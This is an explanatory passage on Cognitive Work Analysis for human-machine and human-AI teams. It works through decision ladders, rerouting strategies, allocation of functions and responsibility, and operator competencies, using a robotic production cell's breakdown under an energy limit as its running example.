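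Shortcuts save much effort but can go wrong without anyone noticing. Rasmussen found that highly trained operators had more or less stopped reading their instruments. They guessed the state of the plant and looked at the panel only to check the guess, which was quick but made them less likely to notice anything else. In the extreme case, an operator who strongly expects a certain event carries out a prepared response at the first signal. According to Rasmussen, people start to reason deliberately only when they notice that they are uncertain. A program switches away from its shortcut only if its designer builds in a test for when to do so. For instance, the shuttles' software could hand over the routing whenever it predicts that the cell will exceed its limit.

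Automation also affects where on the ladder people begin. Operators who follow a plant closely pick up cues such as the clicking of relays, and often sense before any alarm sounds that it is time to act, so they can start partway along. In a highly automated plant they easily lose this awareness. The alarm then catches them unprepared and they have to start from the first step, so a supervisor who deals only with breakdowns is likely to respond slowly.

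Rasmussen and Goodstein suggest designing displays that push experienced operators back towards the full sequence when a hasty response would be risky. Naikar wants designers to support the shortcuts as well, because people prefer them and are usually better at them. The two aims are compatible only if the display helps people notice when a situation is no longer familiar.

### A robot breaks down under an energy limit

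Suppose production robot A stops and will be out of service for three minutes. Three waiting products need an operation that robots B and C can also perform, and they will be late unless all three finish it within 100 seconds. B takes 20 seconds per product and draws 20 units of power while working. C takes 40 seconds and draws 10. The managers have cut the cell's power limit from 100 units to 65. The rest of the cell is drawing 50, including 15 for robot D, whose current work is not urgent.

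The cut to 65% and the three-minute repair come from the Valenciennes team's test scenario, which combined a lowered limit with a breakdown. The other figures are made up, and the example ignores shuttle travel time.

The analyst first writes down the overall goal, which is to process the products on time and within the limit. The table shows the rest of the ladder.

| Step | Question | Information needed | What a machine could do |
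|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Is there a threat to production or to the limit? | Status of each robot; total power | Raise an alarm when A stops |
| Observation | Which products are waiting, and what are the other robots doing? | Positions of shuttles; remaining operations; queues; stocks; power drawn by each robot | Collect the readings and display them together |
| System state | Can the cell finish the three products on time within the limit? | Deadlines; spare power; speeds of B and C; repair time | Calculate the answer and keep it up to date |
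| Options | Is it possible to use B, use C, pause other work or wait for A? | Time and power that each option would take | Generate options and simulate them |
| Goals | Which has priority, punctuality or the limit, and which products may be late? | The managers' priorities | Apply priorities that the managers have set, or ask |
| Target state | Should B process all three products while D pauses? | Comparison of the options | Recommend a plan, or choose one within agreed bounds |
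| Task | Which shuttles must go to B, and which must stay away from D? | Current destinations; D's queue | Draw up the list |
| Procedure | What steps does this take, and in what order? | Time until D can stop | Schedule the commands |
| Execution | Is the cell following the plan? | New readings of power and progress | Send the commands and report deviations |

The cell has 15 units of power to spare, which is enough for C but not for B. C would take 120 seconds to process the three products, so the last would be 20 seconds late. B would take only 60 seconds but would raise the cell's power use to 70 units, which is over the limit. If B and C shared the work, they would finish in 40 seconds but raise it to 80. The robots therefore cannot meet both the deadline and the power limit unless something else changes.

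Whoever reroutes the products needs to know how long A will be out of service, but not why it failed. Rasmussen and Goodstein recommend that in emergencies generally, the actors first consider the consequences for the whole plant, then look for ways to rearrange its functions, and only then search for the root cause. The machine should therefore hold back a detailed diagnosis of A's fault until the supervisor is ready to look for the cause.

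The solution is to pause D, which frees 15 units. B can then process all three products in 60 seconds, and the cell draws only 55 units. An actor could easily miss this option because D cannot perform the operation and has nothing to do with the breakdown. The decision support system at Valenciennes could simulate the effects of changes to the fields, but the supervisor had to think of the changes. A system that also generated options would contribute more at this step.

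If D's product were also urgent, somebody would have to decide whether to let a product be late or exceed the limit, because sensor data cannot settle that choice. The managers could set a priority in advance for a program to apply. If they have not, the program needs a way to get a decision from them or the supervisor. The ladder shows the designer one step where a machine needs a channel to a person, even if it can handle all the others.

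The order of the commands also matters, because the cell will briefly draw 70 units if B starts before D has stopped. The supervisor can use the existing controls to direct the three shuttles to B and make D less attractive to other shuttles, but D may still have to finish the product it is working on. Since B needs 60 of the available 100 seconds, the plan works only if D stops within 40 seconds. B also needs at least three components in stock.

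The Valenciennes team put all of the cell's work functions on a single ladder. For convenience, it also coloured the steps to show whether the supervisor, the machines or both would perform them, although that allocation belongs to the fourth phase. A single ladder is quicker to draw than several, but it obscures the different goals of rerouting products and resupplying robots. Elix and Naikar advise analysts to consider defining separate work functions when they find two quite different goals.

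### The dispute over what the ladder represents

Critics object that the decision ladder is a linear model of a single mind. Erik Hollnagel, a specialist in human-machine systems, treats it as a theory of decision making that explains people's visible behaviour by hidden processes. In a later book, he and David Woods describe information-processing models as sequential and concerned with what happens inside a person between input and output. Klein and several colleagues argue that diagrams of this kind make little sense for decisions in natural settings because they "end up looking like spaghetti graphs". If the ladder is such a model, it is a poor basis for designing cooperation, because cooperative work is not done by one mind in a fixed order.

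In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, Naikar and her colleagues treat the ladder as a template for design, not a claim about how anybody thinks, though they concede that it looks like an information-processing model. They take its states to be states of the work, such as how much power the cell has to spare, and several actors may share the job of finding them out. Each box specifies what somebody must achieve but not how. Work can start at any step, skip steps or repeat them. They add that one could join the ladder's two ends into a loop, and that Maryam Ashoori and Catherine Burns have arranged several ladders in a "decision wheel", on which several actors work at once and affect one another.

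Both sides have some support in the history. Rasmussen's 1974 report is about "the human data processor", and the caption to the diagram describes a sequence of human processing activities, so Hollnagel's reading of the original is fair. But in the same report Rasmussen calls the sequence "very idealized" and says that people often jump backwards and forwards in it. By 1987, he and Goodstein were defining the decision maker as "human or computer" and drawing linked ladders for the designer, the operator and the automatic control system, with messages passing between them. The idea that several actors can share the ladder is therefore much older than the current debate.

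Some admirers still use the decision ladder as a model of human performance. *Revisualizing the Decision Ladder in Terms of Flow* (2026) redraws it as a river, with general knowledge as the main stream and practised skills, such as a guitarist's chords, as the smallest branches. The drawing has no fixed sequence of steps, but it still describes what one skilled person knows.

A fault on the Beijing metro shows why the broader reading is more useful for cooperation. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Task Complexity Analysis Method to Study the Emergency Situation*, describe how a dispatcher saw on a large screen that trains could not enter the area around one station. The dispatcher asked the station's controller to check the signal, then reported to a senior decision-making post. They decided to switch the trains to telephone blocking, a manual method in which stations clear each train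 by phone. Station controllers and drivers carried this out while signal staff dealt with the fault. The alert, observation, choice of target state and execution all appear in this account, but they involve different people, so a ladder for the dispatcher alone would omit most of the work.

Naikar and her colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about how to use the ladder, but it leaves some difficulties. A ladder shared by five actors does not necessarily show who has to tell whom what, so the analyst has to add the messages, as Rasmussen and Goodstein did. The black boxes can also hide a problem with the machine. Software that has learned to turn readings directly into routes may contain nothing that corresponds to options or goals. The supervisor then cannot inspect or correct its work at those steps unless the designers add a way to do so.

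### From tasks to strategies

The ladder shows that somebody must identify the state of the system or find options, but not how, which is the subject of strategies analysis. In his 1974 report, Rasmussen listed several ways an operator could identify what was wrong with a plant: compare the readings with patterns remembered from earlier faults, trace the abnormal readings through the layout of the plant, follow chains of cause and effect, or make a guess and test it.

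These strategies all fill the same box on the ladder, but they need different support. Someone who recognises patterns needs to see many readings together, while someone who traces a fault needs a diagram of the connections. People also change strategy partway through. Naikar describes a worker who is mentally rehearsing one plan, realises that the situation is unfamiliar and starts comparing several. A display or machine that supports only one strategy makes switching harder.

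The standard tool for this phase is the information flow map, which Rasmussen and Vicente both recommend. It shows the steps of one strategy, the information that passes between them and where the actor repeats a step or stops. A map for tracing a fault might start with choosing a point in the system and comparing its reading with the normal value. The actor then searches further along if the reading is normal, or further back if it is abnormal, until only one component remains. A technician or a program could follow the same map. Unlike the ladder, the map has no fixed template, so each strategy needs its own drawing and two analysts may draw the same strategy differently.

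In 2013, Miranda Cornelissen and colleagues proposed the strategies analysis diagram to make the search for strategies more systematic. It extends the abstraction hierarchy with verbs for what an actor could do with each object, and criteria for when an actor might choose to do it. In the production cell, the verbs for a shuttle could include "divert", "hold back" and "send round again", and one criterion could be a shortage of spare power. By following the links from verbs through objects to functions, the analyst can find strategies that no worker has mentioned, but many of the combinations will be useless and weeding them out takes judgement.

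Strategies for teams are harder to separate from the question of who does what. Niu and colleagues distinguish four kinds. Two of them, which concern how the team organises itself and how its options change as members gain experience of working together, already overlap with the analysis of cooperation in the fourth phase.

#### Three ways to reroute the products

The breakdown of robot A allows at least three strategies:

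- Local attraction: each product goes to whichever suitable robot exerts the strongest pull. This needs no overview of the cell.
- One product at a time: an actor takes the most urgent product, sends it to the fastest free robot for which there is enough spare power, and then does the same with the next.
- Comparison of whole plans: an actor works out the time and power for every possible combination of assignments and pauses, and chooses the best.

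With local attraction, the first shuttle would probably go to B, which is faster. B's queue would then weaken its field, the next shuttle would go to C, and the cell would reach 80 units. Somebody could prevent this by turning B's field down, but then all three products would go to C and the last would be late. Taking one product at a time gives the same result, because C is the only robot that fits within the spare power, but it keeps to the limit without anyone having to guess how far to turn down a field, and the arithmetic is simple enough for a person to do.

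Only comparing whole plans is sure to find the option of pausing D. Each of the three products can go to B, go to C or wait for A, which makes 27 assignments. If four other robots can each continue or pause, each assignment can be combined with 16 sets of choices, making 432 plans. The comparison would also find a faster plan, in which D pauses and B and C share the work. That plan takes 40 seconds but uses exactly 65 units, which leaves no margin for error.

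No supervisor could work through 432 plans in the 40 seconds before D has to stop, so an analyst who recorded only what supervisors do would never list this strategy. Naikar argues that analysts should keep such strategies, since workers may avoid a very effective method only because it takes too much effort. The method may become practical if a machine does the laborious part. An analyst who dropped it at this stage would be assuming that a person must do the work, which the analysis has not yet decided.

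If all six of the cell's shuttles needed new destinations, the number of plans would rise to 11,664. A program could add up the power for each plan almost instantly, but simulating every shuttle's movement in every plan could take too long, even for a machine. It might be better to rule out most plans by simple arithmetic and simulate only the best few.

People must also be able to judge the result. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* mentions chess and Go grandmasters who could not tell, at least in time, whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake. The plan to pause D is much easier to check than to find, since a supervisor only has to confirm that B can finish in time and that the total stays below 65. When a machine's plan is too complicated to check this way, its advantage over a simpler strategy may be worth less in practice.

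Even an exhaustive comparison can mislead if the information behind it is incomplete or out of date. Naikar and her colleagues cite a study of military transport scheduling by Emilie Roth and others, in which the machine's options were usually out of date because circumstances or the commander's priorities had changed. When people could adjust the machine's settings and add their own options, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone. In the production cell, a manager might have recently promised D's product to a customer. The program would need a quick way to receive that information, and the supervisor would need to know that the program lacked it.

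The Valenciennes team omitted this phase because the system was still prospective, but analysts do not have to observe strategies in use to describe them. The three strategies here follow from the robots' abilities, the limit and the available controls, all of which designers can know or assume before anyone has worked in the cell. The team would have had to revise this provisional analysis after watching people use the system. But it could have learned from the analysis, before building the decision support system, that supervisors might need help finding plans as well as testing them.

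## Deciding who could do the work and who answers for it

Each of the three strategies for rerouting the products could suit a different actor: the shuttles, the supervisor or a planning program. The analyst matches the work with actors in the fourth phase, social organisation and cooperation analysis. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* distinguishes who could do the work from who does it now and who should do it.

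A record of current practice at Valenciennes would list only the supervisor as the dispatcher of the ground robots. If the analyst instead asks who could dispatch them, a production robot that is running short of components also becomes a candidate, since it lacks only a link to the ground robots.

If treating each person separately would make the analysis too large, the analyst can treat a whole team as one actor. The analyst can also include the people who designed or programmed a machine, because their choices still affect the work.

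### Colouring the earlier diagrams

The fourth phase originally had no diagram of its own, so analysts reused the earlier ones and gave each actor a colour. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes a version that Jenkins and colleagues proposed in 2008. The analyst colours the functions and processes in the abstraction hierarchy by who can perform them, then does the same for each cell of the contextual activity template. Two colours in one cell mean that either actor could do that work in that situation, or that they could do it together.

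Analysts choose the colours using six criteria from the 1994 book by Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Goodstein: competence, access to information and controls, coordination, workload, safety and reliability, and regulations. Some of these apply at the start. For example, an actor without the competence for a job gets no colour for it. Workload is more useful later, for comparing divisions of work that are all feasible.

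Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues coloured the diagrams of the production cell in this way. They assigned some general functions to the human alone and the processes serving those functions to machines alone. They left authority and responsibility with the human.

A supervisor in this position is the only actor who can perform the function, but needs machines to do it. Suppose balancing output against energy use is the supervisor's job. The power readings come from the production robots, and any correction takes effect through their attraction fields. If a reading is wrong or a shuttle fails to respond, the supervisor has no other way of doing the job. People and machines therefore have to cooperate wherever the colour changes along a means-ends link. The designer still has to specify what passes between people and machines, such as readings, commands and a warning when a machine cannot carry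 out a command, because the colours do not show this.

The result also depends on colouring both the functions and the processes. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, note that analysts can allocate general functions, the processes below them or even the values above them. An analyst of the cell would have missed some of the machines' contributions by colouring only the functions, and some of the supervisor's by colouring only the processes.

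The team's hierarchy had already determined the human's authority in the first phase, so that authority is not really a finding. Participants in the later experiment asked for the machines to have more autonomy.

### When the colours have to change

A coloured hierarchy shows the same set of possible performers in every situation. The activity template improves on this by letting the colours differ between situations, but analysts have usually defined those situations as phases of a mission. Bad weather, sensor failure or operator fatigue can occur in any phase and change who can do what. Rauffet objects that the coloured diagrams identify possible allocations but give designers no way to compare them as conditions change.

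Rauffet and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2015. They treat any condition inside or outside the system as a work situation if it could trigger a new division of work. The number of combinations is a difficulty, since five phases of a flight, two kinds of weather, a position inside or outside a combat zone and a full or nearly empty tank already make 40. The analyst therefore describes each condition separately and uses a simple test to find the combinations that need attention.

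For each condition, the analyst marks every pairing of a function with an actor as expected, optional or impossible. When several conditions occur together, the analyst draws up two lists:

- The required list, *R*, contains every pairing that at least one of the conditions makes expected.
- The possible list, *P*, contains every pairing that none of the conditions makes impossible.

If *R* is contained in *P*, the system can cope with the combination. The designer then looks for a division of work *D*, with *R* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *P*, that minimizes a quantity such as workload or energy use. If a function needs only one of two actors, only one of them has to remain on the possible list.

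Rauffet demonstrates the test on an electric bicycle with a navigation system, a battery gauge and sensors that monitor the cyclist. The four functions are propelling the bicycle, planning the route, monitoring the energy of the cyclist and the battery, and watching the road. The motor can assist only while the cyclist pedals, and only the cyclist can watch the road. Six variables, such as the difficulty of the road and the cyclist's tiredness, would give at least 64 combinations, but the analyst describes only eight conditions.

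In one combination, the cyclist is riding fast on an easy, familiar road without a satellite signal. The required list contains only pedalling and watching the road, and the cyclist can do both. The designer can choose between two aims. To spare the cyclist, the motor assists and the automatic monitoring switches off so that the cyclist has less information to take in. To save energy, the machine does nothing, which leaves more charge for a later hill.

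In another combination, the road is difficult and unfamiliar, the cyclist is tired and the battery is low. Somebody has to plan the route, but in the model the cyclist is too tired to do it and the battery is too low to run the navigation system. The list of required functions therefore includes one that no person or machine can perform, and the designers have to examine this combination in full.

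On an unfamiliar road, a tired cyclist can rely on the navigation system, and a cyclist with a low battery can plan the route unaided. Because the cyclist and the system back each other up, a designer who considered one difficulty at a time would have missed the gap, which appears only when both fail together.

Comparing the two lists does not find every conflict. Suppose only the supervisor at Valenciennes can balance output against energy use when the energy limit is lowered, and only the supervisor can drive a ground robot by remote control around an obstacle that has stopped it. If both things happen, each pairing is still possible, so the cell passes the test, but one person may be unable to do both jobs at once. To handle such cases, Rauffet's method lets the analyst record further constraints, such as a maximum number of functions per actor, two actors who cannot work at the same time,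 or work that one actor can start only after another has finished something. These entries take judgement, because it is harder to establish how many demanding jobs a person can handle than how much charge a battery has.

Rauffet presents the bicycle as a first proof of concept and wants to make the method account for time. At present, the designer finds the best division for each combination separately, which could produce a system nobody can work with. For example, if the satellite signal came and went under trees, the cyclist might have to start and stop planning the route every few seconds. A slightly worse division that stayed the same for ten minutes would probably be better.

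### Mapping limits on who can do what

Naikar and Elix object more fundamentally to the standard version of the fourth phase, arguing that analysts end up describing arrangements that people have already observed or consider reasonable. Vicente, for instance, shows how a surgeon and an anaesthesiologist divide their work during an operation and notes that the division may be different beforehand, but both situations are familiar. The models of the first phase cover unforeseen events, but the analyst loses that advantage if he or she then distributes the work only for known situations.

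The objection rests on field studies of teams that reorganise themselves. Rochlin and colleagues found that US Navy aircraft carriers had a strict formal chain of command, but that during complex operations people of lower rank made critical decisions without waiting for approval if they had the relevant information. No plan specified when this would happen or who would take which role.

Bigley and Roberts found something similar in the fire department whose crews sometimes broke the rule about opposing hoses. The first captain to arrive takes command, at least for a while, and assigns roles as more crews appear. Authority can pass to a junior member who knows more about the particular emergency, and a crew whose approach is failing may withdraw and regroup. Bogdanovic and colleagues found that in operating theatres an anaesthetist may help the scrub nurse when the circulating nurse is busy.

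Naikar and Elix therefore propose a diagram of work organisation possibilities, which shows all the work that each actor can be responsible for. The analyst draws it by applying the six criteria to the functions and tasks from the earlier phases and ruling out only what would be unacceptable or impossible in every situation.

They illustrate the procedure with the maritime patrol aircraft for which they had drawn decision ladders. This version carries a crew and has two stations on the flight deck, two observer stations with windows and six workstations in the cabin.

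| Criterion | Effect on the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | The captain must be one of the flying crew, so only they can do work that needs the captain's authority, such as arming weapons |
| Safety and reliability | Two people must share the piloting, although one could manage it |
| Access to information and controls | Only people at the windows can sight targets by eye; only people at the workstations can control four of the sensor systems |
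| Coordination | One person operating all the sensors would need the least coordination |
| Competence | One person could not learn to operate all the sensors in a reasonable time |
| Workload | One person could not operate them all at a manageable pace |

The last three rows conflict, and the analyst resolves this by giving the sensors to more than one person. Workload and coordination seldom set limits that hold in every situation, because a crew may accept a lot of extra coordination in an emergency or overload one member for a few minutes. Most firm limits therefore come from the other four criteria.

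Elix and Naikar define the actors by their location. A person who moves from a workstation to a window can do different work there, whatever their rank. For example, if an electrical failure disables the sensors, several people can move to the windows and search by eye. The diagram allows for this even if no analyst anticipated the failure.

If *n* actors can do a job alone or in any combination, there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to assign it. That gives 3 ways for the two pilots and 15 for the four stations with windows. For the whole aircraft, Naikar and Elix estimated roughly 10²⁷ possible arrangements. Designers only have to give each station the information and controls for all the work that people there could take on, so they do not have to examine every arrangement.

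Training and team structure have to match the displays. A display that lets an observer help with navigation is of little use if the observer has never learned how. If the range of work is too much for one person, Naikar and Elix suggest decision aids, simpler displays or a period as deputy to someone more senior. All of these cost money, so a designer with a small budget will have to leave some of the possibilities unsupported.

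The full case study, which Elix and Naikar published in 2021, is evidence that analysts can use the diagram to design a team for a real aircraft. Testing whether crews organised this way handle surprises better than other crews would require a separate comparison. Naikar and Elix acknowledged in 2016 that the approach still lacked validation. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* later added that the final design of such teams seemed to depend more on a broad picture of the work than on the details of the analysis, so an analysis requiring much less effort might have been enough.

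#### The production cell

The following illustrative table applies the same idea to the cell at Valenciennes. It separates what the actors could do with the existing links from what they could do if the designers added new ones.

| Function | Actors with the necessary links | Further actors, given new links |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering of products | Supervisor | Decision support system |
| Routing between robots | Shuttles, supervisor | Decision support system |
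| Dispatch of ground robots | Supervisor | Decision support system, production robots |
| Driving of ground robots | Ground robots, supervisor | – |
| Balancing of output against energy use | Supervisor | Decision support system, production robots |

There are 9 ways to assign the five functions with the existing links and 3,087 with the new ones. In the aircraft, access to a window is a physical fact, but in the cell much of the access depends on software that designers can change. An analyst who treated every missing link as permanent would exclude machines for no good reason.

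New links can also cause trouble. If both the supervisor and the software can adjust a robot's field, one may strengthen it while the other weakens it. The table shows that both could dispatch a ground robot, but not how either would learn that the other had just done so. Some of the 3,087 arrangements would work only if the designers solved this problem, and others may not be worth the effort.

### Extending the diagram to machines

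In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, Naikar and her colleagues argue that teams of people and AI systems will also have to organise themselves. They reason that people and machines can increasingly do the same jobs, and that which of them should do a job depends on the circumstances. In complex settings, each will also have access to something the other lacks. Designers cannot foresee every circumstance, so they cannot fix the best division of work in advance, even with rules for changing it. They should instead make many divisions possible and let the people and machines settle on one as they work.

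The paper again uses ambulance dispatch as an example. One patient has a broken leg and another is having a heart attack. A machine sends the nearest first-aid crew to the first patient and the nearest crew trained in resuscitation to the second. A dispatcher who is not too busy notices that the first-aid crew is closer to the heart attack and sends both crews there, so that the patient gets some help sooner. Later, a chemical accident injures hundreds of people. The dispatchers direct specialised crews to the burns victims, while the machine continues to handle routine calls and works around their decisions.

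The example is a good argument for letting people and machines influence each other's choices, but a less convincing one against planning. A designer could have anticipated that the closest crew might not be the best qualified and programmed the machine to consider sending two. The chemical accident is a better argument against planning, because nobody could have listed in advance which crews and supplies a new kind of injury would require.

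In 2023, Naikar and her colleagues described machines that matched or surpassed people at well-defined tasks, and language models that could attempt unfamiliar tasks but were still at an early stage. Machines can now do many more tasks, which strengthens the premise that their abilities overlap with people's. Of the six criteria, competence now rules out fewer machines, so the limits come more often from regulations, safety and access. For example, a very capable program still cannot take account of a blocked road that one dispatcher mentions to another if it has no way of receiving the remark.

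Naikar and her colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated that the method could be used to design self-organising systems of people and AI. They also considered the means of communication between people and machines a major unsolved problem. This problem is serious because the evidence for self-organisation comes from human teams. Firefighters share training and a language, and they can see when a colleague is struggling. A machine that can do a colleague's job may have none of these advantages, and without them, the freedom to organise themselves could lead two actors to do one job while another goes undone.

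Rauffet's method is stronger on this point. It checks whether somebody can perform every required function under a given combination of conditions, and it can compare the divisions of work that remain. Its weakness is that it covers only the conditions the analyst thinks of. For a factory cell with a few known kinds of breakdown, an analyst could sensibly use the diagram to find out who could do each job and then run Rauffet's test on the likely combinations. In a large emergency, the test would cover less of what might happen, and the actors would need more freedom to depart from its results.

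### Trust between teammates

Actors who are free to choose a partner need a basis for choosing. Baber and colleagues propose that each actor keep an estimate of how much it can trust each of the others, and move that estimate up or down a "ladder" as it gets new information. The estimate has three parts. Capability is whether the teammate can do the job and is available. Predictability is how likely the teammate is to succeed. Integrity is whether the teammate will respect the team's values and the limits on its work instead of pursuing its own goal.

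The third part matters for machines that perform their tasks well. A shuttle at Valenciennes can reach a suitable robot and is very likely to succeed. But when the energy limit is lowered, the shuttle lacks integrity in this sense, because it follows the strongest field even if the cell then uses too much power. A supervisor who judged the shuttles only by how reliably they arrived would trust them too much.

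Baber and colleagues explored the idea in a simulation of four software agents finding their way through a maze. They used an abstraction hierarchy to define the mission and coloured its processes by role. One agent led, one collected tokens, one went through gates, and a "neutral" one followed the leader and helped teammates. The aims conflicted because an agent that was supposed to get out quickly might also have to make a detour to collect a token. A red square was a token to the collector but a trap to the leader, so agents could not assume that a teammate would interpret a square as they did. On each turn, an agent could either move or send a message, so it could not move on a turn when it asked for help.

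The team scored each agent from 0 to 3 on four functions. The collector and the neutral agent both totalled 9, but the collector scored 3 for gathering tokens and 1 for helping teammates, while the neutral agent scored 0 for gathering and 3 for helping. The totals are therefore a poor guide to which agent should get a particular job. An actor choosing a partner needs the separate scores, and should probably refuse a partner that fails on integrity, even if it is highly capable.

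When Baber and colleagues ran the simulation in different configurations, the combined measure of trust rose and fell as they had expected. These runs tested whether the model behaves as intended. They involved no people and give no evidence that teams using the ladder divide their work better. The simulation, which came after the 2023 admission, does apply the fourth phase to artificial agents, but it uses coloured diagrams and a maze, so it falls well short of the demonstration Naikar and her colleagues wanted.

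Baber and colleagues suggest treating an allocation as a kind of contract between the actor who does the job and the actors it affects. This would be useful even without the scores. At Valenciennes, a ground robot that took on a delivery could commit to an arrival time and report any delay. The supervisor could then hold back a product that needed the delivery, or send the other ground robot, before the production robot ran out of components.

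### Who answers for the outcome

An actor can do a job without being in a position to answer for the result. In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) suggest adding decision points and responsibility points to the description of a system. An actor has a choice of action at a decision point and identifies the consequences of its decisions at a responsibility point.

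The shuttle example shows why it helps to mark both decision points and responsibility points. A shuttle reaches a decision point whenever more than one robot could process its product. It has no responsibility point for energy use, so nobody can identify the effect on energy use until someone adds up the power. The designer has to decide who will add it up and whether they will have the total early enough to change the shuttle's destination.

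The word "responsible" can cause confusion. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) separates the different meanings of "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". If the cell exceeds its energy limit, the shuttles may have caused the excess, the supervisor may have had the job of preventing it, and the managers may have to explain it to the owners. An analyst who wrote only "supervisor" beside the energy limit would not have specified in which sense the supervisor was responsible.

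Researchers who use Cognitive Work Analysis have given different answers on whether a machine can share responsibility. In their work on the ladder of trust, Baber and colleagues want the system as a whole to be accountable. They regard both the failure and the accountability as shared when a person relies too much on automation, becomes less attentive and misses a risk. But in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, published two years later, Baber, Salmon and Waterson say that responsibility cannot be given to an AI system and that designers have to build human oversight into the organisation around it.

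The earlier view is right about causes, since a system that makes people less attentive contributes to what they miss. The later view is safer for assigning responsibility. A program cannot compensate anyone or explain itself to an inquiry as a person can, so any accountability assigned to it would in practice fall to nobody. The analyst can still account for the system's contribution by including its designers and owners among the actors, since they may have to answer for a display that encouraged the supervisor to stop checking.

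#### New work for people

Baber, Salmon and Waterson examine a highway maintenance team that uses an AI system to schedule its work. They conclude that the system is more than a tool, which would appear among the physical objects at the bottom of the abstraction hierarchy. It contributes to processes and general functions, and through these it influences the values on the second level. For example, a schedule could reduce the risk to road workers by closing a lane for longer, but this would delay drivers more, and somebody has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

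Introducing the system therefore creates work for people. The staff who manage traffic might have to take on maintenance scheduling as well, or the highway engineers might need a new role for someone to work with the system and confirm its schedule. Either change could require more coordination with everyone else. An estimate of the labour saved by automating the scheduling would have to subtract this extra work, which an analyst would miss by only moving existing tasks from people to the machine.

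The engineer who confirms the schedule also needs to be able to judge it. If the display shows only which lanes will close and when, the engineer can check for obvious clashes but cannot tell whether the system has postponed an urgent repair, because the display omits the condition of the road. Confirming the schedule would then make the engineer answerable for a choice they could not see. To take responsibility for the schedule, the engineer would need to see the condition of the road and the main alternatives, and have the power to change the schedule.

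#### Time to decide

The breakdown at Valenciennes raises the same problem over a much shorter period. In the example, the plan to pause robot D works only if D stops within 40 seconds, so that robot B can finish the three products by the 100-second deadline. Suppose the software takes 25 seconds to find and display the plan. The supervisor then has 15 seconds, which is enough to check the plan's timing and power use but not to call a manager and ask whether D's product has become urgent. The supervisor could reasonably answer for those checks, but not for missing a change in priority that there was no time to ask about.

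The managers could rank the products before the run and would then answer for the ranking. The designers could also give the supervisor more time by having the software start robot C on the products immediately. The cell would then draw 60 units, which is within the limit of 65. C would finish two products in 80 seconds, and B could process the third in the remaining 20, so D would have to stop after 80 seconds instead of 40. This would leave the supervisor about 55 seconds to decide. If the supervisor never approved the pause, C would process the third product as well and finish it 20 seconds late, without breaking the limit.

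Analysts can look for such problems by treating oversight as a piece of work and applying the six criteria to it. They would ask whether the supervisor has access to the necessary information and controls, is competent to judge the plan, and has enough attention to spare from other work. The criteria do not mention time separately, so analysts also have to check whether the supervisor can meet the deadline. If the supervisor fails on any of these, the designers have to change the system or give the responsibility to someone else.

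A person may pass this test when the system is new and fail it a few years later. *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* lists the loss of practical expertise among the risks of automation in hazardous industries, along with overload and weakened human authority over decisions. An engineer who only confirms schedules gets little practice in drawing them up, and may lose the knowledge needed to notice a bad one. *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* (Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for dividing functions that starts with a thorough task analysis and aims to give people a meaningful role, so that they do not become complacent or lose their skills. For the highway team, that might mean having the engineers draw up some of the schedules, even where the system could do it faster.

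## Specifying the competencies of people and the machine's know-how-to-cooperate

The last phase of Cognitive Work Analysis, which Vicente called worker competencies analysis, deals with what the work demands of those who do it. An engineer who no longer knows enough to spot a bad schedule, for example, lacks a competency. According to *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, the analyst first gathers the demands found in the earlier phases, such as speed, tolerance of heat or creativity, then compares them with what people and machines can do and works out the consequences for training, team structure and displays.

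Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Goodstein called this phase "user profile analysis". Naikar and her colleagues prefer "actor competencies analysis", and the change of name makes a practical difference. An analyst who studies only workers will tend to take the machine as given and ask what people must learn to cope with it. If a ground robot does not report when it will arrive, this analyst would train supervisors to estimate the time. An analyst who treats the robot as an actor too could also require it to report its arrival time, which would probably cost less than training every new supervisor.

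### Skills, rules and knowledge

This phase usually uses Rasmussen's 1983 distinction between three ways of controlling an activity. Skill-based control is practised movement that needs little conscious attention, such as a supervisor steering a ground robot by joystick after a few weeks of driving it. Under rule-based control, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a known response, such as sending a delivery whenever a production robot is down to four components. Knowledge-based control is needed when no known response fits and the person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works.

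One activity can involve skill-, rule- and knowledge-based control at once. For example, the supervisor may be steering round a box while following a rule about which robot to supply first and wondering why the cell is using so much power. People also switch between these kinds of control during a task. Beginners reason through steps that later become rules and then habits, and experts may return to reasoning when something unexpected happens.

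Rasmussen linked each kind of control to a different way of using information, which matters for the design of displays. For example, someone adjusting a slider follows the cell's power reading continuously and corrects the slider as the reading changes. Someone applying a rule needs to know only that the reading has passed 65 units. Someone trying to explain the rise needs to see the reading together with what each robot is doing. A red light that comes on at 65 units would be enough for applying the rule, but would not help with adjusting the slider or explaining the rise.

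Naikar and her colleagues use the distinction to describe how actors deal with their surroundings, not what happens inside them. On that reading, a shuttle that follows the strongest field is under rule-based control, however its software works. Knowledge-based control is no longer limited to people, since language models can attempt tasks they weren't trained for. But the paper also warns that a trained model may fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. The designer should therefore specify what the machine can do in an unfamiliar situation and how it will recognise one. A ground robot might be able to plan a new route but keep to the old one because it cannot detect that the floor layout has changed. Naikar and her colleagues say that researchers still need to explore how the method can account for "intelligent" machines.

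The Valenciennes team left this phase out, but it used the distinction to interpret the supervisor's two controls over the shuttles. Moving a slider changes a production robot's field, but the shuttles still choose where to go. The team compared this with influencing a rule- or knowledge-based decision. Picking a target for one shuttle bypasses that shuttle's decision. The team compared this with skill-based control. The two controls make different demands on the supervisor, who may have to reconsider a chosen target if that robot breaks down, whereas the slider leaves the shuttles free to respond to the next change.

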